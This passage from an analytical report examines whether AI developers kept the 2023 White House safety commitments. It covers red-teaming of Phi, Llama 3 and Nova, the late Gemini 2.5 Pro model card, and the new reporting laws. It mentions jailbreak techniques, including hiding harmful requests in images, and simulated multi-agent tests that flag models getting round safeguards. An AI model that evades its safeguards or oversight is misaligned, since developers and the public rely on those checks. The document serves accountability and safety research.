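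Microsoft took much the same approach to Phi-4 in December 2024. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team tested the model for two weeks and found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more training. In simulated conversations meant to make the model break its rules, Phi-4 gave at least somewhat harmful answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the Phi-3 model of the same size. The safety section cites Microsoft's own Responsible AI principles as its basis. It includes no results for CBRN weapons, and Microsoft acknowledges there that the model needs further red-teaming across a broader range of harms.

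Nearly all of these tests measure how the models behave, not what they could do if they stopped refusing. The difference matters more for Phi than for GPT-4o or Claude, because anyone can download Phi and train it further to remove the refusals. A low rate of harmful answers is reassuring for ordinary use of Phi-4, but it is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the model.

### Meta's cyber benchmarks and Llama 3

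In December 2023, within five months of signing the commitments, Meta published *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), which announced a project to share safety tools with other developers, starting with cybersecurity benchmarks. Meta said they would "help address risks outlined in the White House commitments", which links the commitments fairly directly to a newly built test.

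The benchmark only partly matched the listed risk area, however. As described in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), it measured how often a model suggests insecure code and how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack. Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, the models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time and complied with 53% of the requests for help. The commitments are about models that help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, but insecure suggestions mostly endanger honest programmers who accept them, and a model that agrees to help with an attack may still be unable to do it well.

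Meta had moved closer to that question by the time it released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) names the commitments among the sources that informed its choice of risk categories, and it includes a study of cyber uplift. The participants were 62 Meta employees, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 were technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Llama 3. The researchers recorded how long people took and how far they got through four phases:

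1. surveying the network;
2. identifying a possible vulnerability;
3. exploiting it;
4. gaining wider privileges on the system.

Meta found no statistically significant uplift.

This measurement was more relevant than the cyber tests of GPT-4o and Claude 3, in which the model worked alone, but its design has weaknesses. Everyone used the search engine first and the model second, so practice could have inflated the model's apparent benefit and tiredness could have hidden it. The two challenges may also have differed in difficulty. And an hour is a short time to learn to use an unfamiliar tool well, especially for novices who don't know what to ask.

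*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main report on the models, includes a similar study of chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional attack, some with Llama 3 and some without. Meta again found no significant uplift. The study nominally covers more of the first risk area listed in the commitments than the GPT-4o and Claude 3 cards, which reported weapons tests only for biology.

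"No significant uplift" means that any effect the study measured could have been due to chance, and a small study can miss a real effect. The finding also applies only to the model as Meta tested it. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning that users can download the trained network. They could later train it on specialist papers or connect it to better tools, and Meta could not withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Meta therefore needed a larger margin of safety than a company that can change or switch off its model.

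### Amazon's Nova report

Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024. Their technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), mentions the commitments twice. It first states in general terms that Amazon had signed them, along with later agreements. It then introduces the section on external red-teaming by saying that Amazon works with outside testers "in accordance with our commitment to the US White House". Amazon was the only one of the three companies to cite the commitments, in a report on its main models, as a reason for tests it had already arranged.

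| Outside tester | Subject | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content safety company | Hate speech, extremism, political misinformation and attacks on the model's security | More than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | Biological weapons | 30 questions, with experts judging accuracy and usefulness to an attacker, then closer probing of worrying answers |
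| Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University | Chemical weapons and hazards | Automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals and on the hazard ratings of 362 common ones; scenarios about buying chemicals and mixing them remotely |
| Nemesys Insights, a risk consultancy | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight experts in two teams, with six hours to plan each of two scenarios, followed by further question-and-answer tests and uplift studies |

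In one of the two Nemesys scenarios, a violent group obtains and uses radioactive cobalt, and in the other, a violent group obtains highly enriched uranium and moves it across borders. Amazon's own staff did the cybersecurity red-teaming and developed more than 300 techniques for bypassing the models' safeguards, such as hiding a harmful request inside an innocent-looking image.

Amazon had outside testers for every kind of weapon on the White House list, and for nuclear weapons too. It reported no test of self-replication, although it had started a partnership with METR. It gave no scores for the outside weapons tests, so readers learn which risks concerned the testers but not whether those concerns were justified. Google's report on Gemini 1.0 left out the same information about its outside testing and, unlike Amazon's, didn't name the testers.

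Amazon said it chose the testers partly for their work with other AI developers and their contributions to government and industry standards. The Deloitte team, for instance, used to be Gryphon Scientific, which had helped OpenAI write the biology questions for GPT-4o. Similar tests could also have spread between companies this way, because a developer that promises to use independent experts has only a few specialist firms to choose from, and those firms bring methods they have already used elsewhere. The commitments may well explain why Amazon hired outside testers, but the testers' earlier work better explains what they tested.

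### Nova Premier and Amazon's safety framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon sets a critical threshold for each and will not deploy a model that exceeds one unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (July 2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues applied the framework to what was then Amazon's most capable model. They judged it safe for release "as per our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". The paper does not mention the White House commitments, which Amazon had cited for Nova seven months earlier.

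A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its instructions can enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public tools and research allow. Nova Premier scored 84% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 66% on those about hazardous chemistry, two or three percentage points above its predecessor, Nova Pro. It improved much more on practical laboratory work, finding the right correction for a faulty procedure 48% of the time, up from 34%, and scoring 23% on a harder test with open-ended answers, up from 10%.

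Nemesys then asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

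Krishna and colleagues correctly present this as a result within the safety limits, but it reads more like a warning. The threshold depends on how much the model helps a non-expert, which the study didn't measure. The experts graded answers without comparing people who had the model with people who did not. All 120 questions were on biology, so the only chemical evidence is one multiple-choice test, and the paper gives no separate result for radiological or nuclear weapons.

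**Cyber operations.** Nova Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. In one, it unpacked a compressed program and found the hidden text. In another, it produced a correct attack plan, but Amazon's content filters stopped it from writing the final code. In several others, it described the right method but did not finish. Krishna and colleagues suggest that these failures reflect safety training more than a lack of knowledge. If so, the solve rate is a poor measure of what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic had reduced this problem with Claude 3 Opus by testing a version that refused less often.

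Amazon's threshold for automated AI research requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. A model could greatly speed up dangerous research and still not meet it. Nova Premier fell far short. When asked to repair a language model with corrupted data, it worked out much of the model's structure from error messages but submitted a version that crashed. METR reviewed transcripts from six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or performed much worse than the reference solution. METR also noticed that the filters were on during some of the tests and recommended repeating those tests with the safeguards off.

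One of the research tests was closer to the "system interaction" on the White House list. Amazon had several copies of a model work together or compete in 100 simulated projects, with access to realistic tools, and used other models to flag unsafe behaviour such as getting round safeguards. Amazon reported that these models flagged 32% of the copies of Nova Premier, nearly double the 17% for Nova Pro. It thought the more capable model simply behaved in more complex ways, and found on review that none of the flagged behaviour crossed a threshold.

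*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) fills part of the gap on uplift by reporting a study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold, but it meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and closer monitoring of radiological topics. The result suggests that radiological tests, which the GPT-4o and Claude 3 cards lacked, are worth running even when a model's biology test results are acceptable.

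### The frameworks of Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta published their first frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft's framework tracked capabilities in CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

| Listed risk area | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Yes, plus nuclear | Yes, plus nuclear | Chemical and biological only |
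| Cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System interaction and tool use | No separate subject | No separate subject | No separate subject |
| Self-replication | No separate subject | Partly, under autonomy | No separate subject |
| Societal risks | No | No | No |

The change was considerable for Microsoft, at least on paper. The red-team categories for Phi-3 had come from a standard for everyday harms, and the company now had a written list of dangerous capabilities to look for in its most capable models. For Meta, the framework mostly confirmed the two subjects it had already studied with Llama 3. Microsoft also continued the annual reports it had promised in July 2023, most recently the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

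Having a framework does not guarantee good tests. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a company would have to commit to a costly step, such as pausing development. These phrases are similar in their vagueness to "significant attention" in the White House text that the frameworks replaced, although the frameworks do describe thresholds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field. They also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

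### Whether the models were in scope

The scope clause of the July 2023 commitments limits them to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. Whether they applied to the models discussed here depends on the model family. Where they did not apply, the model reports are a weaker test of the commitments.

The clause lists Titan among the existing models that a new model would have to surpass to be covered, so Amazon had made no promise about testing its earlier Titan models.

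Phi-3 was almost certainly outside the commitments' scope too. Its smallest model scored 69% on MMLU, a broad exam on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. Microsoft argued that releasing the family would add little risk because larger models and other information were already available. The scope clause reflects much the same idea, that a model weaker than those already on the market changes little. The argument is good but incomplete, because most of the stronger models ran on their developers' computers, where the developers could monitor and block users, and nobody can do that when a model runs on a user's own laptop.

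Phi-4 is harder to classify. It has only 14 billion parameters, but it beat GPT-4o, which had helped to train it, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But it was bad at following detailed instructions and scored 3 out of 100 on a test of factual recall, partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline questions it could not answer. It would be odd to call it more powerful "overall" than GPT-4, and a company could fairly argue that the commitments did not cover it.

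The case for counting Nova Pro and the largest Llama 3 model as in scope is reasonable if the clause's frontier stayed at the models of July 2023, and weak if it moved with the industry. Nova Pro scored 85.9% on MMLU, about level with the GPT-4 of 2023 and behind GPT-4o's 88.7%. In Meta's tests of image understanding, the largest Llama 3 model beat GPT-4's vision version on every benchmark and trailed GPT-4o on most. Both models would be in scope under the September wording, which compares a model with the company's own previous best. Amazon cited the commitments for Nova without discussing whether the model was in scope.

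The clause sets a level of power that applies equally to models a company hosts and models anyone can download. Llama 3's openness therefore gave Meta neither an exemption nor a stricter duty. A stricter duty would have been easy to justify, because an open-weight model is more usefully compared with what people can already download and modify than with the best commercial systems. By that measure, a model can add to the risk even if it trails those systems.

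## The Gemini 2.5 Pro reporting dispute and the laws that now require reports

In March 2025, Google opened its strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public three weeks before it published a model card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card for it. Critics accused Google of breaking the sixth White House commitment, in which companies promised a report for every "significant" new release "within scope". Both companies' defences depend on how one reads those words. Laws in California and the European Union now require testing or reporting, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. The companies meant their 2023 promises to last only until such regulation arrived, so the new laws may have ended them.

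### Google's release without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". In its launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". A few days later, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the release a broken promise to the US government and pointed out that the post never used the word "safety". By Google's own account, the model was ahead of the rest of the industry, which put it within the scope clause of the July 2023 commitments.

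Transformer also accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, another voluntary agreement, which Google and other developers signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report publicly on its abilities and limits. They agreed to be open about their risk assessments unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in the assessments, whereas the 2023 text asks companies to use independent experts but does not ask them to identify those experts. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, which helps to explain why Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all issued theirs around then.

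Google had still not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the White House commitments "almost certainly" covered the model. They added a third pledge, the G7 code of conduct of October 2023.

Google first replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no report because the release was experimental. TIME later summarised her as saying that Google uses such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it publishes a card when the model goes into production. But days before she spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, saying it wanted to get the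 model "into more people's hands asap".

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The company told Kahn and Nolan (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It also said that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family".

### What the card contained

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) does badly against the contents that the sixth commitment requires.

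| Required by the sixth commitment | In the card of 16 April |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Five automated tests of ordinary safety; a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon" |
| Limitations that affect how people should use the model | A short list, including made-up facts and weak causal reasoning |
| Effects on fairness and bias | No discussion |
| Results of adversarial testing | Mentions red-teaming but gives no results |

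Google gave the five scores only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In text, for example, the new model broke content rules 3.6 percentage points less often, but readers could not tell whether the rate had fallen from 4% or 40%.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, but said it might have finished them and be holding back the results until the full launch.

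Google's wording gives his suspicion some support. In the April card, it wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release", and it listed the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among them. By the version of 9 May, Google had dropped the words "prior to release" and described the framework tests separately. It also wrote that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. These changes are consistent with Google releasing the model based on its predecessor's results and running the full tests later, but they could also be ordinary editing, since the May card covered two versions of the model with different release dates.

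Relying on the predecessor model is defensible in principle because Google's alert thresholds leave a margin for this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google first published Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release.

The ordinary safety scores had also changed by May. For the same version of the model, the improvement on text rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, and the improvement on images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google said it had revised the tests and the two sets of figures were not comparable. Changes this large suggest that readers shouldn't put much weight on either set, even if the revised tests are better.

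### The letter from British lawmakers

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published. The letter relied on the Seoul commitments, from a summit that Britain had co-hosted. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the signatories wanted Google to do three things:

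- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model;
- publish safety reports on a set timeline for every release;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that its other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which it had not named in its reports. But it also said the institute had received the model only after the March release.

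PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes two charges. The first is that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first card came so late and did not mention outside testing. The second is that Google plainly broke its promise to explain the role of outsiders, because it would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. The second charge seems stronger. Google could have tested the model early and reported late, and the Seoul text does not require companies to give governments access before release. But Google left a direct question about government testing unanswered from April until August, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to explain the role of outsiders.

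### Whether an experimental release is "significant"

Google had just advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leading model, so it could not easily argue that the model was outside the scope clause. Doshi's explanation instead amounts to saying that an experimental version is not yet a "significant" public release, the kind for which the sixth commitment calls for a report. The 2023 text does not define "significant", so Google's reading is possible.

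That reading is weak, though. A company could reasonably delay the report for a release to a few hundred testers, but a release to hundreds of millions of people is significant in any ordinary sense. If the company's label decided whether a release was significant, a company could delay its report indefinitely by keeping the label on. The required contents of the report also count against Google, because they include the adversarial tests a company ran to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. A company that ran those tests before release has something to publish on release day.

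A better defence for Google is that the commitment set no deadline, and Google did eventually publish a report. OpenAI could have said the same about GPT-4o and about Deep Research, a research tool it released in February 2025, also 22 days before its system card. Google's plan to write one full report per model family is harder to defend, because the commitment covers "all" significant releases and one family can contain several. Bankston worried that Google might stop reporting separately on versions it had trained further for fields such as cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

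According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Federal Trade Commission had warned by July 2023 that it would monitor AI companies' public statements. To win a deception case over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agency would have had to prove that Google's reading of "significant" was wrong.

### GPT-4.1 and the industry frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025. It told reporters it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, and OpenAI published a system card for those two on the day it released them.

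This reply depends on scope and is stronger than Google's. GPT-4.1 was not "overall more powerful" than the best models already on the market. In the comparison in Google's May card, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on graduate-level science questions, against 84.0% for the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.6% against 63.8% on fixing real software faults. OpenAI claimed a new record for GPT-4.1 on one test of understanding long videos, but that does not make the model more powerful overall. GPT-4.1 would probably be out of scope under the September 2023 clause too, since OpenAI had stronger models of its own.

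OpenAI's argument fails only if the clause's "frontier" always means the models of July 2023. The clause would then cover almost every major release since, but that reading is odd because a frontier normally moves as models improve.

The result is still unsatisfactory, because customers got a stronger model with less information about its safety. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities and rated it a medium risk overall. It advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, for instance by 10.5 percentage points on a test of following instructions. OpenAI could reasonably argue that o3 was stronger still and had passed its tests, so a weaker model from the same company was unlikely to be more dangerous. But it would have had to show that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the abilities that matter for each risk, and a short system card would have been the natural place to do that.

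### Anthropic's commitments page

While Google and OpenAI disputed what the commitments covered, Anthropic faced questions about whether it still held to them. In early 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the finding on 6 March, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's reply that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. His assurance does not explain why the company deleted the text.

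An archived copy of Anthropic's tracking page (Anthropic, 2024) lists the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of promises. The copy is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so it could come from just before the deletion or from a later correction.

In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic lists the related commitments under each area of its work. Under risk assessment and public reporting, it lists the G7 code and the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. This omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the White House commitments, because the archived page omits them under the same headings but includes them in its closing list.

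The 2026 page also describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and now cites in its system cards. The company uses it to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further. The compliance framework covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. These risks nearly match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework omits bias and tool use, which the White House had listed.

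### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company may leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

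The law does not prescribe any tests. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

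This definition does not cover bias, and it does not clearly cover helping a human hacker find a vulnerability, which is the White House's main example of a cyber risk.

SB 53 would have changed both disputes of 2025. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to use this exception, since Doshi described experimental releases as a way to collect feedback. It would probably have failed, because a company that wants more people to use its model as soon as possible has some other primary purpose. OpenAI could not have justified the lack of a report for GPT-4.1 by saying it had a better model, since the law's threshold is based on the computing power used in training, not a model's rank. GPT-4.1 would have needed a report if its training used more than 10²⁶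 operations, but OpenAI has not published how many it used.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's AI Act requires more testing but less publication. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the paperwork goes to regulators.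 Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic endorsed the code as advancing "transparency, safety and accountability".

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
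| Testing | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own framework | Follows the company's framework | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing |
| Publication | Framework, plus a report with each new frontier model | Framework | Summary of training data; safety summary only where necessary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
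| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion in Europe but only $1 million in California, which is less than it takes in in an hour. The American fines may work mainly because they come with an official finding that the developer broke a promise, which the White House commitments had no way to produce.

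### Whether the commitments have expired

Both versions of the commitments contain the same expiry clause. In the July text, the White House wrote that companies "intend" their promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force.

Together, the eight commitments cover more than any of these three laws. They include rewards for people who report flaws, research on societal risks, and AI for problems such as cancer. SB 53 comes closest to covering the sixth commitment, because it requires a public report on each new frontier model, with a deadline and a penalty, but it leaves out fairness and bias. The EU act comes closest to covering the first, because it requires adversarial testing and its concept of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The clause treats the commitments as a single package, so the more natural conclusion is that they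 remain in effect. One could also argue that each commitment expires when a law replaces it, in which case the sixth has largely expired for big developers in California.

The clause also does not specify which government's regulations count. The White House promised in the same document to "pursue bipartisan legislation", which suggests it had federal law in mind. There is still no federal equivalent of California's SB 53, and Anthropic called for one when it published its compliance framework. It argued that the California law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition grew.

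The text names no official to declare the commitments over and sets no procedure for a company to withdraw. Clark clearly stated in March 2025 that Anthropic still accepted them, but that was before SB 53 became law, so his statement doesn't settle whether Anthropic thinks the clause has since taken effect.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the White House returned to voluntary arrangements with an executive order. It called for a framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The article reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export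 controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The new framework probably does not trigger the expiry clause, because it is voluntary and so hard to call a regulation. It also does little to support the public reporting that companies promised in 2023. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the government would not release information about the framework.

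## Signatories and non-signatories compared with the list of risk areas

Wang and colleagues judged that only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that they red-teamed their models in all five listed risk areas. xAI, which never signed, reported no tests in any of these areas when it launched its first model in 2023. By 2026, it was reporting weapons and cyber tests that were similar to the signatories' and covered much of the list.

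### Scores for the 16 signatories

Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They gathered model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies, and used an AI search service to look for more. A company got a point on an indicator if these documents showed it had done what the indicator described. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Nova for Amazon. When the two scorers disagreed, all four authors discussed the case and decided the score.

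The average company met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first seven companies, came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. The size and ambition of the companies seem to explain this gap better than the idea that early signatories may have taken their promises more seriously. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average.

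Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because their main models produce neither. Palantir got a full score for protecting model weights because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it does not develop frontier models. They did not make the same allowance for red-teaming, on which Palantir scored zero. The average red-teaming score was 35%, with the six forum members averaging 67% and the other ten companies 17%.

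### Who got credit for red-teaming

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies credited |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Tests by its own staff, covering at least misuse, societal risks and national security | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | An organised exercise by outsiders, with a description of what they did | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
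| Coverage of risks | Red-teaming in every listed risk area | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce got no red-teaming points at all.

Four of the eight companies credited with external red-teaming (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) got the credit for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest at a hacking conference in August 2023. Taking part in the contest is weak evidence that a company kept its promise to draw on "independent domain experts". Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but got no credit for either kind, because it had not explained which risks the internal exercises covered or how it organised the external ones.

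Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost the coverage point over tool use or self-replication, the two areas that concern how a model acts, and not over biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google's report on Gemini covered CBRN and societal risks but not system interaction and tool use. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for either tool use or self-replication, and they marked Microsoft down for leaving out self-replication. Nvidia's gaps were more basic, since its published account of red-teaming did not adequately cover CBRN or cyber capabilities.

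In July 2024 a Meta spokesperson confirmed one of these gaps, saying that the company did not specifically test for self-replication, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The spokesperson added that Meta did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This argument is reasonable for a model that would have to break into other computers to spread, but weaker for a model with money to rent a computer, as in ARC's test of GPT-4.

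### Published results

Companies did better on public reporting, with an average of 64%, but mostly on the easier indicators. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all but Apple listed prohibited uses. Far fewer published results about safety:

- five companies reported evaluations of severe risks such as CBRN (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI);
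- seven discussed societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- five reported the results of adversarial testing.

The companies scored 17 of a possible 48 points on these three indicators, the same as on the three red-teaming indicators. The totals are related because a test that a company did not disclose could not earn a point for red-teaming either.

Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published some safety results but received no point for severe risks. Cohere tested its model for toxic language and bias, while IBM and Nvidia reported safety evaluations that did not include CBRN. These companies had mostly tested whether a model would embarrass or offend a customer, which matters commercially even to a company that has made no commitments to the White House.

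### Problems with the scores

Wang and colleagues gave a score of zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it. Only the sixth commitment requires publication. A company that tested its models for every weapons risk but published no results, as Anthropic does for nuclear risks, would appear to have done no such testing.

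The study's standard for coverage is also stricter than the commitment. Companies promised only "significant attention", which need not lead to a test, whereas the study required red-teaming in every area. This is a sensible way to make a vague promise checkable by outsiders, but a company could fail the indicator and still have kept its commitment.

Some of the individual judgements are based on weak evidence. Amazon got no credit for external red-teaming because the scorers found "no relevant evidence", but *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes outside testers for both ordinary harms and CBRN. Wang and colleagues used the same report elsewhere to credit Amazon with CBRN evaluations, and noted that it described external red-teaming without giving results. The zero looks like a mistake. Correcting it would raise Amazon's overall score from 67% to 70% but would not change the coverage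 result, because Amazon reported no test of self-replication for Nova.

For coverage, the study judged Amazon on a document about an older model, Titan, and Meta on a policy summary Meta had prepared for the 2023 UK summit. It judged Microsoft on PyRIT, the company's framework for red-teaming generative AI. PyRIT's list of risks shows what the tool can help test for, but Microsoft's staff could have tested for other risks without it. The conclusion about Microsoft may still be right. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for self-replication, and Microsoft's paper on Phi-3 reports no such test. The study treated Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, though the model was a year old by the cut-off date.

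Anthropic may have benefited from the opposite problem. The one-line justification for its coverage point mentions red-teaming for national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Google lost the same point for omitting tool use. The Claude 3 card and its addenda were better evidence because they deal with both tool use and self-replication. But they give no separate chemical or radiological results, so "full coverage" is still a generous description.

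A yes-or-no score also doesn't show whether a test was careful or hasty. OpenAI got all three red-teaming points for o1, the model in the study. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of a different model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The scoring would not have caught the same problem with o1.

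The study has no baseline, which is its biggest limitation for measuring the effect of the commitments. Wang and colleagues scored the companies at only one date, with no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that had not signed. OpenAI would probably have earned all three red-teaming points in March 2023, because its staff and outside experts had already tested GPT-4 in all five areas, so its perfect score for 2024 is not evidence of change. Anthropic would have missed the coverage point in July 2023, since it had published no tests of cyber capabilities or tool use, so its later point is at least consistent with an effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within about six months, partly to clarify what they changed because of their promises.

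### The companies' own accounts

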